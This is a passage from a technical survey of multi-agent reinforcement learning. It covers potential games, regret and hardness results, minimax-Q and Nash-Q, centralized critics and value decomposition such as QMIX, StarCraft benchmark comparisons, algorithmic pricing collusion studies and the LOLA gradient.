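This is negative when y is below 1/6. If both agents start with a probability below 1/6, they both move toward B and end up with 2 instead of 10.

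When the agents have different rewards, even the maximum of the potential can be bad for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the potential is highest when both agents defect.

### Potential games under weaker assumptions

Three papers from 2026 extend these guarantees, and each adds assumptions. Barakat and colleagues allow objectives other than a sum of rewards, such as visiting all states equally often or matching a human expert's visit frequencies. Their proof requires each agent's objective to be a concave function of how often agents visit each state and take each action there. Finding an equilibrium by gradient steps also requires a potential. Getting within ε of an equilibrium takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with exact gradients, or 1/ε⁵ samples if the agents must estimate gradients from their own play.

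In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) study agents that see only part of the state. They assume that each agent has a local state that only its own actions affect, while rewards depend on all agents. One of their examples is transmitters that share a radio channel. Under this assumption, other agents' learning can change an agent's rewards but not its transition probabilities, whereas it usually changes both. The rewards at each step must also have a potential, which together with the separate local states gives a potential for the whole game.

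To avoid policies that depend on the whole history, Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that the difference between two different beliefs about the hidden state shrinks by at least a fixed fraction with each new observation. If that fraction is 30%, less than 3% of the initial difference is left after 10 observations. Because old information fades, the agents can use a short window of recent observations and still get close to an equilibrium. The amount of data needed grows slightly faster than a polynomial, but not exponentially with the number of agents.

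In practice, a game may have only an approximate potential, and agents may be unable to freeze their policies while they collect data. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) covers both cases. The potential may be wrong by up to α, and in the fully online version each agent updates its policy after every step, using a single cost sample from the current state. Earlier work had shown that fully online learners converge in exact potential games, but gave no convergence rate.

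The drawback is a slow rate. After T steps, part of the bound on the average distance from equilibrium shrinks as 1/T^(2/15), so halving that part takes about 181 times as many steps. With frozen policies, the rate is 1/T^(1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The bound also includes terms that do not shrink as T grows, which depend on α, on errors in the agents' estimates, and on how much one agent's action can change the transition probabilities. The guarantee is therefore most useful in large systems, such as road networks, where each agent has little influence on the state.

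### Regret

For general-sum games, computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even when there is only one state, so researchers often aim for low regret instead. An agent's regret is the difference between what the best single policy would have earned in hindsight and what the agent actually earned. Over T episodes, it is

Regretᵢ(T) = max Σ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢᵗ) − Σ Vᵢ(πᵢᵗ, π₋ᵢᵗ)

Here πᵢᵗ and π₋ᵢᵗ are the policies of agent i and of the others in episode t, and the maximum runs over fixed policies πᵢ′. For example, suppose player 1 in matching pennies wins 52 of 100 rounds and loses 48, for a total of 4. If player 2 showed heads 60 times, always showing heads would have earned player 1 a total of 20, so player 1's regret is 20 − 4 = 16.

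Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so that the average regret per episode goes to zero. Regret treats the other agents as part of the environment in that it holds their past policies fixed, although they might have learned different ones if agent i had acted differently.

In a repeated one-shot game, some efficient algorithms guarantee sublinear regret against any opponents, including opponents that adapt. If all players use such algorithms, the average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. The two agents that watched the same coin in the matching game were in such an equilibrium, since either would have lost by ignoring the coin. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the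 reverse is not true, because the players' actions in a Nash equilibrium must be independent.

### Hardness results for general-sum games

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves three negative results about whether the same approach works in games with many states. Guaranteeing low regret against arbitrary opponents was already known to be intractable in such games, so the paper considers an easier goal, in which every player runs the same algorithm independently and only has to achieve sublinear regret against the others.

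| Number of players | Policies that players may use | What the theorem rules out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Depend only on the current state and step | Any polynomial-time algorithm, even if the game is known | PPAD ≠ P |
| 3 | May depend on the history | Any polynomial-time algorithm, even if the game is known | PPAD ⊄ RP |
| m | May depend on the history | Any algorithm with fewer than 2^Ω(m) queries, if the game is unknown | None |

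Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player one-shot game is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Most researchers believe that these hardest problems are in neither P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, nor RP, the class that it can solve in polynomial time with the help of random choices.

In the last row, a query means playing an episode and observing the result, and the exponent Ω(m) grows at least in proportion to the number of players, m. If the bound were exactly 2^m, learning would take about a thousand episodes with 10 players and about a billion with 30. The bound is proved without any unproven assumption, but it doesn't rule out learning from a reasonable number of episodes when there are only a few players.

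In their proofs, Foster and colleagues convert any two-player one-shot game into a stochastic game of similar size. A polynomial-time algorithm for the stochastic game can use only a limited list of policies. If every player has low regret over that list, one can efficiently convert the list into an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. A fast algorithm for achieving low regret would therefore also give a fast way to find such equilibria, a problem that most researchers consider intractable.

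The problem is hard because regret compares each player with policies that use history. A player can often infer from the early steps of an episode which policy on the list its opponents are using, and exploit it for the rest of the episode. In the earlier example with an unknown partner, the agent did this by copying the partner's first move. Regret stays low only if such inferences bring little gain, which forces the players' policies to be close to best responses to one another. An earlier paper achieved sublinear regret by comparing players only with policies that ignore history, a much weaker standard.

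These bounds also hold for a central controller that directs all players and, in the first two theorems, knows the whole game, so decentralization alone does not explain them. The controller fails as long as it must output a list of joint policies in which the players randomize independently. In one-shot games, by contrast, independent learners can efficiently achieve sublinear regret even with many players.

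The theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that ensures low regret for every player in every general-sum game. Because they concern the worst case, they are compatible with the guarantees for zero-sum and potential games, and they do not show that independent learning fails in a typical application.

### What V-learning still achieves

A coarse correlated equilibrium of a stochastic game can still be found if the players may correlate their actions. *V-Learning* (2021) presents an algorithm that finds one with almost no communication and without any agent observing the others' actions. Each agent estimates a value for every state and step, and separately learns which of its own actions to choose there, using a bandit algorithm, which is a method for choosing repeatedly among actions with unknown rewards. The bandit algorithm works even if the rewards shift over time, so it can tolerate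 changes in the other agents' policies.

To play the equilibrium that V-learning finds, agents draw on their behavior from throughout training, not just their final policies. They need the same random seed, which they can share in one message before play begins. At each step, they use the seed to pick a past training episode that visited the current state, and each agent acts as it did in that episode. If the agents picked episodes separately, they could lose the correlation between their actions. In the matching game, agents that played A together in half of the episodes and B together in the rest would match only half of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium, and the players need no shared seed.

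According to the survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the number of episodes needed is proportional to

H⁵ S A_max / ε²

up to logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, and A_max the number of actions of the agent that has the most. For the 7 agents with 6 actions each from the first section, the bound thus contains a factor of 6 instead of the 279,936 joint actions. The dependence on episode length is much less favorable, since doubling H multiplies the bound by 32.

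V-learning is consistent with the hardness results. Foster and colleagues point out that its training phase uses the kind of independent policies their first theorem covers. Unless PPAD equals P, those policies can't guarantee every agent sublinear regret during training. V-learning's guarantee applies only after training, when the agents share a seed.

*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games in which an agent's reward depends only on its own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as total traffic on a road. Its bound has the same form as the one above, so this structure does not reduce the dependence on episode length, states or actions. It is still an open question whether a similar method can learn Nash equilibria in these games.

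## Learning over joint actions and centralized training

In a game with one state, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, joint-action values stay correct when another agent changes its policy. In a game with many states, a joint-action value also includes the return from later states, which depends on how all the agents act there. A joint-action learner therefore needs a rule for valuing the next state.

### Minimax-Q

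For two-player zero-sum games, Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed such a rule in 1994. The learner assumes that its opponent will do as much damage as possible. If a is the learner's action and o the opponent's, the update is

Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a, o) ]

and the value of a state is the most that the learner can guarantee there:

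V(s) = max min Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

The sum runs over the learner's actions and the minimum over the opponent's. The maximum runs over probability distributions π, since the learner may randomize. The algorithm, called minimax-Q, is otherwise ordinary Q-learning.

Suppose an attacker can go left or right while a defender guards one side. An attack on the guarded side is worth 0. An attack on the unguarded side is worth 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. If the attacker goes left with probability p, it gets an average of 0.5(1 − p) when the defender guards the left and p when the defender guards the right. The attacker can guarantee only the smaller of these averages, which is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. The state is therefore worth 1/3 to the attacker, whereas always attacking the same side would guarantee it only 0.

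An independent learner that trains against a defender that guards each side half the time would value going left at 0.5 and going right at 0.25. It would always go left, and a defender that learned this could stop every attack.

With more actions, the learner finds the best probabilities by linear programming, a method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. Minimax-Q solves a linear program at every update, which is slow. In games where players alternate moves, such as checkers, a deterministic choice is always good enough, so the calculation is much simpler.

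Littman tested the algorithm on a small version of soccer. Two players on a 4-by-5 grid choose moves at the same time, and the game carries out the moves in random order. A player with the ball loses it if they try to enter the other player's square. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. Each policy trained against either a random player or another learner of the same design.

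He then froze each policy and tested it against a random player, a hand-written policy and a challenger (a new Q-learner trained specifically to beat that policy). The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

| Algorithm and training opponent | Against random | Against hand-written | Against challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
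| Q-learning, random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

Each challenger learned in the MDP that the frozen policy induced, so the last column measures how easy the policy is to exploit. The ordinary Q-learning policies never scored against their challengers because they were deterministic, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defense. A fully trained minimax-Q policy should break even with any challenger, so a million steps of training were not quite enough.

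Results against the hand-written policy were a poor indicator of this weakness, because the policy that won 76.3% of those games had, by luck, learned a perfect defense against that opponent.

Minimax-Q provably learns the correct values if the players keep trying every joint action in every state and the learning rates meet the usual conditions. The players don't have to agree on an equilibrium, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. But the learner doesn't exploit weak opponents. If an opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors always plays rock, minimax-Q still plays each move with equal probability and averages 0, while an independent learner soon plays paper and wins every round.

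### Nash-Q and the choice of equilibrium

Assuming the worst makes less sense in a general-sum game, where hurting the learner may also hurt the other agents. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, assume equilibrium behavior instead. Each learner keeps a table of joint-action values for every agent. It treats the entries for the next state as the payoffs of a one-shot game, finds a Nash equilibrium of that game, and uses each agent's equilibrium payoff as the state's value for that agent:

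Qⱼ(s, a) ← Qⱼ(s, a) + α [ rⱼ + γ Nashⱼ(s′) − Qⱼ(s, a) ]

Here a is the joint action, and Nashⱼ(s′) is agent j's payoff in the chosen equilibrium. The learner has to observe every agent's actions and rewards. With 7 agents and 6 actions each, it needs almost 2 million table entries per state.

The difficulty is that a game can have several equilibria. In Chicken, two agents each stay or leave. If only one stays, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. Both get 6 if they leave and 0 if they stay. The three equilibria give the agents 7 and 2, 2 and 7, or 4.67 each. Suppose each agent computes its values from the equilibrium it prefers. With a discount factor of 0.9, each adds 6.3 to the value of the action that leads to the state where they play this game. Once there, both stay and get 0.

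According to Albrecht and colleagues, Nash-Q provably converges under either of two conditions. The first is that every one-shot game that arises during learning has a joint action that gives all agents their highest possible payoff. The second is that every such game has a saddle point, an equilibrium where any agent's deviation would benefit the others. Under either condition, all equilibria of the required kind in a given game have the same payoffs, so it does not matter which one the learners pick.

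These conditions are severe because they apply to the tables at every stage of learning, not just to the final values. Shoham and colleagues consider a game very unlikely to meet them, and point out that a designer could hardly check this in advance. They also note that agents with correct values still don't know which equilibrium to play. If the agents have an outside way to agree on one, it is unclear why they need learning to coordinate.

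Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games that violated its convergence conditions. It always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning. Even when only one agent used Nash-Q, both did better than when both used single-agent Q-learning.

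Other algorithms keep the joint-action tables and change the rule for valuing the next state. Friend-or-Foe Q-learning uses the highest value of any joint action if the other agent is a friend, and the minimax value if it is a foe. Correlated Q-learning uses a correlated equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate through a shared signal. In Chicken, for example, a mediator could tell both agents to leave half of the time, and otherwise tell one agent, chosen at random, to stay and the other to leave. Neither agent gains by disobeying, and each gets an average of 5.25. Linear programming finds such equilibria efficiently, but the agents still need a rule for choosing one and a source for the signal. No general conditions are known under which correlated Q-learning converges.

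Some methods of this type would fail even with a perfect way of choosing among equilibria. Albrecht and colleagues describe a game by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which the equilibrium cannot be recovered from the joint-action values. Agent 1 acts in state 1 and agent 2 in state 2, and each can keep play in its own state or send it to the other. The discount factor is 0.75.

| State | Action | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
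|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Send | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Send | 0 | 0 |

No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. If agent 2 keeps, agent 1 does better by sending. Agent 2 then does better by sending too. That makes keeping better for agent 1, and once agent 1 keeps, agent 2 does better by keeping as well. In the only equilibrium whose policies depend only on the current state, agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12.

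At that equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth exactly 4 to agent 1, so its table doesn't show that agent 1 must send two thirds of the time to make agent 2 indifferent. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that changing only the rewards can produce another game with the same equilibrium Q-values and a different equilibrium. An algorithm that chooses actions from these values alone must therefore miss the equilibrium in at least one of the two games.

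The computation required is another obstacle. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) write in their survey, *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, that methods based on equilibria either assume unlimited computing power or have been confined to small grid worlds.

### One learner for the whole team

As in the climbing game, agents with a shared reward can also end up at the wrong equilibrium. Wang and Sandholm point out in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* that the problem is worse if the agents don't know the game and their payoffs are noisy.

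A central learner avoids this by choosing every agent's action. It treats the joint action as one action, so a team game becomes an MDP and ordinary Q-learning applies. In the climbing game, a central learner stores a value for each of the nine joint actions. After trying them all, it picks the one worth 11. A partner's choices cannot lower its estimate of action a, because it controls both agents.

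If every agent observes the full state, the agents can still act separately after training. An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so each agent can keep a copy of the controller, compute the joint action and perform its own part. This fails when agents see different things. If the best joint action depends on what two robots see in different rooms, neither can compute it alone.

The larger problem is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Albrecht and colleagues note that three agents with six actions each already have 216 joint actions, too many for most standard single-agent algorithms to handle easily. The number grows because each agent brings new decisions. Ten traffic lights with two settings each have 1,024 combinations whether one agent controls them all or ten agents control one each.

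Agents with different rewards pose another problem, because Q-learning maximizes a single number. Adding up the rewards changes the objective. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a central learner that maximizes the sum makes both agents cooperate, although each would gain by defecting. In some games, no way of combining the rewards leads to an equilibrium.

### Centralized critics

Centralized training with decentralized execution is a compromise in which the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions during training, usually in a simulator, but each agent's finished policy uses only its own observations. Actor-critic methods are well suited to this because the critic is needed only for training. It can therefore receive any information the designer has, as long as the actor does not depend on that information during execution.

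Lowe and colleagues introduced one such method, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), in 2017. Each agent i has its own critic, which receives all agents' observations x and actions, and returns one estimate of agent i's return:

Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)

Each agent has a separate critic, so the agents' rewards can differ. The actor chooses a continuous action, such as how hard to push. The algorithm calculates how the critic's estimate would change if agent i pushed slightly harder while the other agents' actions stayed the same, and adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the estimate.

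This arrangement also reduces the problem of stale experience. If a stored transition includes the full state and everyone's actions, the probability of the next state stays the same when the partners' policies change. But the critic's target is

rᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

where the next actions come from the agents' policies. That part of the target still shifts as the partners learn.

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, use a centralized critic to assign credit for a shared reward. For one agent at a time, the critic receives the state and the other agents' actions, and returns a value for each action that the agent could have taken. With 6 actions it returns six values, so the network does not need an output for every joint action. The update uses the difference

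Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′) Q(s, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, runs over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′, with the other agents' actions held fixed. It gives the team's expected return if agent i had resampled its action from its policy.

The earlier example with 101 agents shows how the baseline helps. Suppose the other 100 agents add T to the team's reward, and the remaining agent contributes 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it contributes 1, the team's reward is T + 1 and the baseline is T + 0.5, so the difference is 0.5. If it contributes 0, the difference is −0.5. T cancels out, along with the random variation that made the shared reward so uninformative.

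Multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO) has a simpler critic, which receives information about the global state and outputs one number, the expected return from that state. The algorithm compares this number with the rewards that followed and makes the agents' actions more likely if the outcome was better than expected. Because the critic does not receive the actions, it cannot separate one agent's contribution from another's as COMA's can.

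MAPPO is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a single-agent policy-gradient method that discourages large policy changes. With a common setting, PPO's objective stops improving once an action's probability rises 20% above its value at the start of the update, for example from 0.5 to 0.6. Independent PPO uses the same rule with a critic that receives only the agent's own observations, so comparing it with MAPPO nearly isolates the effect of centralizing the critic.

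### Value decomposition

Value decomposition applies centralized training to Q-learning in games with shared rewards. Each agent i has a network that estimates the values Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) of its own actions from its own observations. During training, the algorithm combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into a team estimate, Q_tot, and compares it with the shared reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then updates all the agents' networks together to reduce the difference.

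The combination must ensure that if each agent picks the action it values most, the resulting joint action also has the highest Q_tot. The agents can then find this joint action by choosing separately, without searching through all the joint actions.

Value decomposition networks (VDN), from 2017, add the individual values:

Q_tot = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(o_N, a_N)

A sum meets the condition, but many rewards cannot be written as a sum of one term per agent. In state 1 of the two-state game, the agents receive 1 if both play 1 and 0 otherwise. If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the best-fitting sum gives each agent 0.375 for playing 1 and −0.125 for playing 0. Q_tot is then 0.75 when both play 1, 0.25 when only one does, and −0.25 when neither does. The best joint action still has the highest value, but all four values are wrong.

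QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

A small mixing network satisfies this condition by combining the values with weights that cannot be negative. Another network sets those weights from the global state, so the same individual values can combine differently in different states. QMIX can represent the reward in the two-state game exactly. If each agent values action 1 at 1 and action 0 at 0, taking the smaller of the two values gives the correct reward for all four joint actions.

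The condition also means that each agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its partners are doing at that moment. Removing action c from the climbing game leaves a payoff table that QMIX cannot represent:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 |

Action a is better for agent 1 when agent 2 plays a, and b is better when agent 2 plays b. Whichever action agent 1 values more highly, Q_tot cannot be lower for that action than for the other, regardless of what agent 2 plays, so it must be wrong for one of agent 2's actions.

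The network's errors depend on the training data. If all four joint actions are equally common, the monotonic table with the smallest squared error keeps the 11 and replaces each of the other entries with their average, −17.67. The agents then both choose a, which is the best joint action. But suppose each agent has come to play b 90% of the time. Both play a in only 1% of the data, and the best fit ranks b above a. It keeps the 7 and sets Q_tot to −27.8 for the other three joint actions, including both playing a, for which the agents received 11.

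More flexible decompositions can represent such tables but are harder to train. The methods above differ in the inputs and outputs of their centralized part during training.

| Method | The centralized part receives | It returns |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | All observations and actions | One agent's expected return |
| COMA | The state and the other agents' actions | A value for each action of one agent |
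| MAPPO | The state | The expected return from that state |
| VDN | The values of the chosen actions | Their sum |
| QMIX | The same values and the state | A monotonic combination of them |

### The same gradient with a different variance

A centralized critic has more information than a decentralized one, but this does not necessarily improve the direction of the policy updates. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu et al., 2021) proves that the expected policy gradient is the same with either critic if both have learned the correct values for the current policies.

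The reason is that a correct decentralized critic contains the average of the centralized values over the partners' current behavior. In a game where everyone observes the state,

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Agent i's gradient multiplies a value by ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s), which does not depend on the partners' actions. One can therefore average over those actions before multiplying, as a decentralized critic does, or after multiplying, by averaging over many samples from a centralized critic.

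When agent 1 plays a in the climbing game with a random partner, a centralized critic returns 11, −30 or 0, depending on agent 2's action. A decentralized critic always returns the average of these values, −6.33. The centralized values have a standard deviation of 17.3. Lyu and colleagues prove that a centralized critic can never reduce the variance of the gradient in this setting, and may increase it.

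COMA's baseline does not change the expected gradient either. When both agents choose at random, its differences average −2.89 for a, −2.22 for b and 5.11 for c, so agent 1 learns to play c, just as an independent learner would. The critic has exact values for all nine cells, including the 11, but the actor must choose without knowing what its partner will do. The best way to change each policy still depends on the partners' current policies, so it changes whenever they do.

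A centralized critic can still be useful because the theorem assumes the critics are correct, and a decentralized critic may take longer to become correct. If agent 2 switches to always playing a, the centralized value of 11 is still right, but the decentralized value has to rise from −6.33 to 11. With a learning rate of 0.1, it is still 1.7 too low after 22 further tries of a. A decentralized critic also has to average out the partners' randomness while it learns. With a centralized critic, that averaging happens in the actor's updates instead, and the critic has more inputs to learn from.

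The proof assumes that the critics condition on the agents' observation histories. If agents see only part of the state, a critic that receives only the state cannot distinguish cases in which they have seen different things and will act differently. Its values can then bias the gradient.

### From Tan's hunters to StarCraft

Results depend on what information a task requires. In Tan's 1993 experiments, hunters on a 10-by-10 grid chased randomly moving prey and saw only the cells around them. Tan compared independent Q-learners with hunters that shared what they saw, their experience or their learned policies. Extra observations helped if the hunters could use them efficiently. Sharing experience or policies sped up learning but required communication.

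The difference was largest when two hunters had to catch the prey together. Hunters that took account of their partner's position eventually did much better than independent ones. They sometimes learned more slowly at first, because including the partner's position enlarges the table and the hunters update each entry less often. The improvement came from knowing where the partner was, not from learning values for joint actions.

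Later comparisons often used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only nearby parts of the map. QMIX was for some time one of the strongest methods on it. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, de Witt and colleagues (2020) found that independent PPO matched or outperformed leading centralized methods on many of these battles, with little tuning. They suggested that independent PPO tolerates some forms of non-stationarity. A plausible reason is that PPO limits how much each agent's policy changes in an update, which also keeps each agent's partners from changing abruptly.

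In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results with more careful tuning. Independent PPO and MAPPO performed similarly on most maps. In one very hard battle, with six units against eight, both had median win rates above 80%, while QMIX stayed near 10%. Independent PPO's results there varied widely between runs. Since both PPO methods beat QMIX by so much, the learning algorithm must have mattered more in that battle than whether the critic was centralized.

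The independent agents in these tests shared one neural network, so every agent learned from the whole team's experience and all of them changed together. Robots from different companies, or a robot and a person, could not train this way.

The battles also required less coordination than they seemed to. Ellis and colleagues showed that policies could win a substantial share of some of the original battles while observing only the time step and the agent's identity, so they could not respond to their partners. Their revised benchmark, SMACv2, varies the units and their starting positions so that memorizing a sequence of moves no longer works.

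### Cooperative, competitive and mixed games

Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) made a wider comparison in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*. They compared independent PPO and deep Q-learning with several centralized methods on four games, using five random seeds and no tuning. As in the StarCraft tests, agents shared a network wherever they had the same observations and actions.

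In one cooperative game, two agents each had to reach a landmark whose identity only the other agent knew, so they had to communicate. After 240,000 episodes, independent learners without memory scored lower than the centralized methods. Adding a recurrent network to independent Q-learning raised its scores to match those of the centralized methods. MAPPO did as well without memory as with it.

The other cooperative game was a two-player version of Space Invaders. MAPPO scored highest, but independent Q-learning outperformed QMIX and COMA. Lee and colleagues note that players in this game can pass through each other and don't need to coordinate to score well. QMIX and COMA also used recurrent networks, and recurrence lowered scores in this game whenever it was tested directly, so their poor results may have had little to do with centralized training.

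Independent learners in Space Invaders did not do noticeably worse with a shared reward than when each player was rewarded for its own hits. Assigning credit was fairly easy because there were only two players and they had the same task. Lee and colleagues attribute MAPPO's advantage to a critic that receives the joint action, which is doubtful because the standard MAPPO critic receives the state without the actions.

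In a competitive test, they trained each method on Pong for 60,000 episodes and then played the resulting policies against one another on both sides of the screen. Only two methods won more than half of their games. A form of Q-learning that explicitly models its opponent did best, and independent Q-learning was close behind. A Pong player can do well by following the ball, whatever the opponent's strategy. The shared network may also have helped, because it learned to play both sides. It needed an input indicating which paddle it controlled, and nearly every method struggled without one.

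Independent learning did worst in the mixed game, where three slow predators had to trap one faster prey. None of the agents shared a network. Predators trained by independent PPO or Q-learning did not learn to work together. MADDPG's predators did only slightly better than Q-learning's, while MAPPO's scored much higher. The rewards of MAPPO's predators and their prey rose and fell in turn as each side adapted to the other.

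Lee and colleagues attribute the independent predators' failure to the lack of a shared network. But MAPPO's predators also had separate networks, so this cannot be the whole reason. The high score of the prey trained by Q-learning is also hard to interpret, because that prey faced predators that could not cooperate, and the study did not test it against MAPPO's predators.

The untuned settings complicate every comparison between Q-learning and the other methods. Independent Q-learning used several refinements to the basic algorithm and, in its simpler form, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, while PPO, MAPPO and MADDPG used two layers of 64. The comparison between independent PPO and MAPPO is easier to interpret because both used the same layer sizes, learning rate and limit on policy changes.

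In 2024, Albrecht and colleagues still described independent learning as an important baseline that is often competitive with the best multi-agent algorithms. More recent evidence suggests that StarCraft scores may also be a poor guide for ranking methods. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (Papadopoulos et al., 2025) compared well-known algorithms on a broader range of team tasks, some with image observations. Many of the algorithms with the best reputations from StarCraft and simulated football did worse there than standard, older methods.

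## Self-interested learners that anticipate one another

Centralized training requires one party to train all the agents, which is rarely possible when they have different owners. Each agent then learns separately to maximize its own reward, and its actions influence what the others learn. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can earn less reward by ignoring this influence.

### The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

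In the iterated version, two agents play many rounds and can react to earlier ones. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Each agent then gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and its partner gets −1.

Repetition adds equilibria. If both agents play tit-for-tat and the discount factor is at least 0.5, neither can gain by changing its policy. But always defecting remains an equilibrium. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that most games of any complexity have infinitely many equilibria, some of them arbitrarily bad.

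Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p if agent 2 has just defected, and with probability p + s if agent 2 has just cooperated. The number s measures how strongly agent 1 reacts. Tit-for-tat has p = 0 and s = 1. Agent 2 simply cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game, agent 1 cooperates in a fraction p + sq of the rounds, so the average rewards are

V₁ = 2q − (p + sq)

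V₂ = 2(p + sq) − q

When q rises, V₂ changes at the rate 2s − 1. If agent 2 is a naive learner, it follows the gradient of its own return as if its partner were fixed, so agent 1's reaction entirely determines whether agent 2 learns to cooperate (s above 1/2) or to defect (s below 1/2).

If agent 1 is also a naive learner, it will not discover this. Its gradient is −q for s and −1 for p, because with q held fixed, cooperating only lowers its reward. Agent 1 lowers both numbers, agent 2 learns to defect, and both agents end up with 0. Agent 1's gradient is correct for agent 2's current policy, but it leaves out the effect of s on later values of q.

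### Pricing algorithms that kept prices high

Independent learners do not always learn to defect. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms that set prices by independent Q-learning. Undercutting a rival resembles defection, since it attracts customers now but leaves both firms worse off if both do it. Each firm chose among 15 prices, and the state was the pair of prices the firms had charged in the previous period. Each firm's Q-table therefore had 225 states and 3,375 entries.

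The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to collude, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the profit from one-period competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, they typically earned between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. A firm could learn to expect this reaction because the state included last period's prices.

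Researchers have since disputed how robust the result is. The firms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which is far too long for a real business to experiment with its prices. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) analyzed how the algorithm works in *Artificial Collusion* and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that the outcome depends on how the programs learn. Prices stayed high when a firm updated only the value of the price it had charged, but were close to competitive when it also updated the values of the other prices, using the profits those prices would have brought.

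Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that programs stopped sustaining high prices outside the setting in which they had trained. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted to one particular rival.

Part of the dispute is about why prices were high. The programs may have learned to punish undercutting, or they may have stopped exploring before they discovered that undercutting is profitable. Customers pay too much in either case, but in the second case a better learning algorithm would bring prices down.

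Even a program that has learned how its rival reacts does not account for the rival's learning. Its Q-values can reflect the rival's price cut in the next period, but not how its own prices gradually change the rival's Q-table.

### LOLA's extra term

Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, puts the partner's learning into the gradient. Suppose each policy has a single parameter, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take an ordinary gradient step with learning rate η:

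Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

It then maximizes its return after that step, which is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + Δθ₂ ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Both factors in the last term depend on θ₁, so the derivative with respect to θ₁ has three parts:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)(∂V₁/∂θ₂) + η (∂V₂/∂θ₂)(∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the naive gradient. The second term multiplies the effect of θ₁ on agent 2's step by the value of that step to agent 1. LOLA adds this second term and omits the third, which involves no influence on what agent 2 learns. When policies have many parameters, the same formula holds with vectors and matrices.

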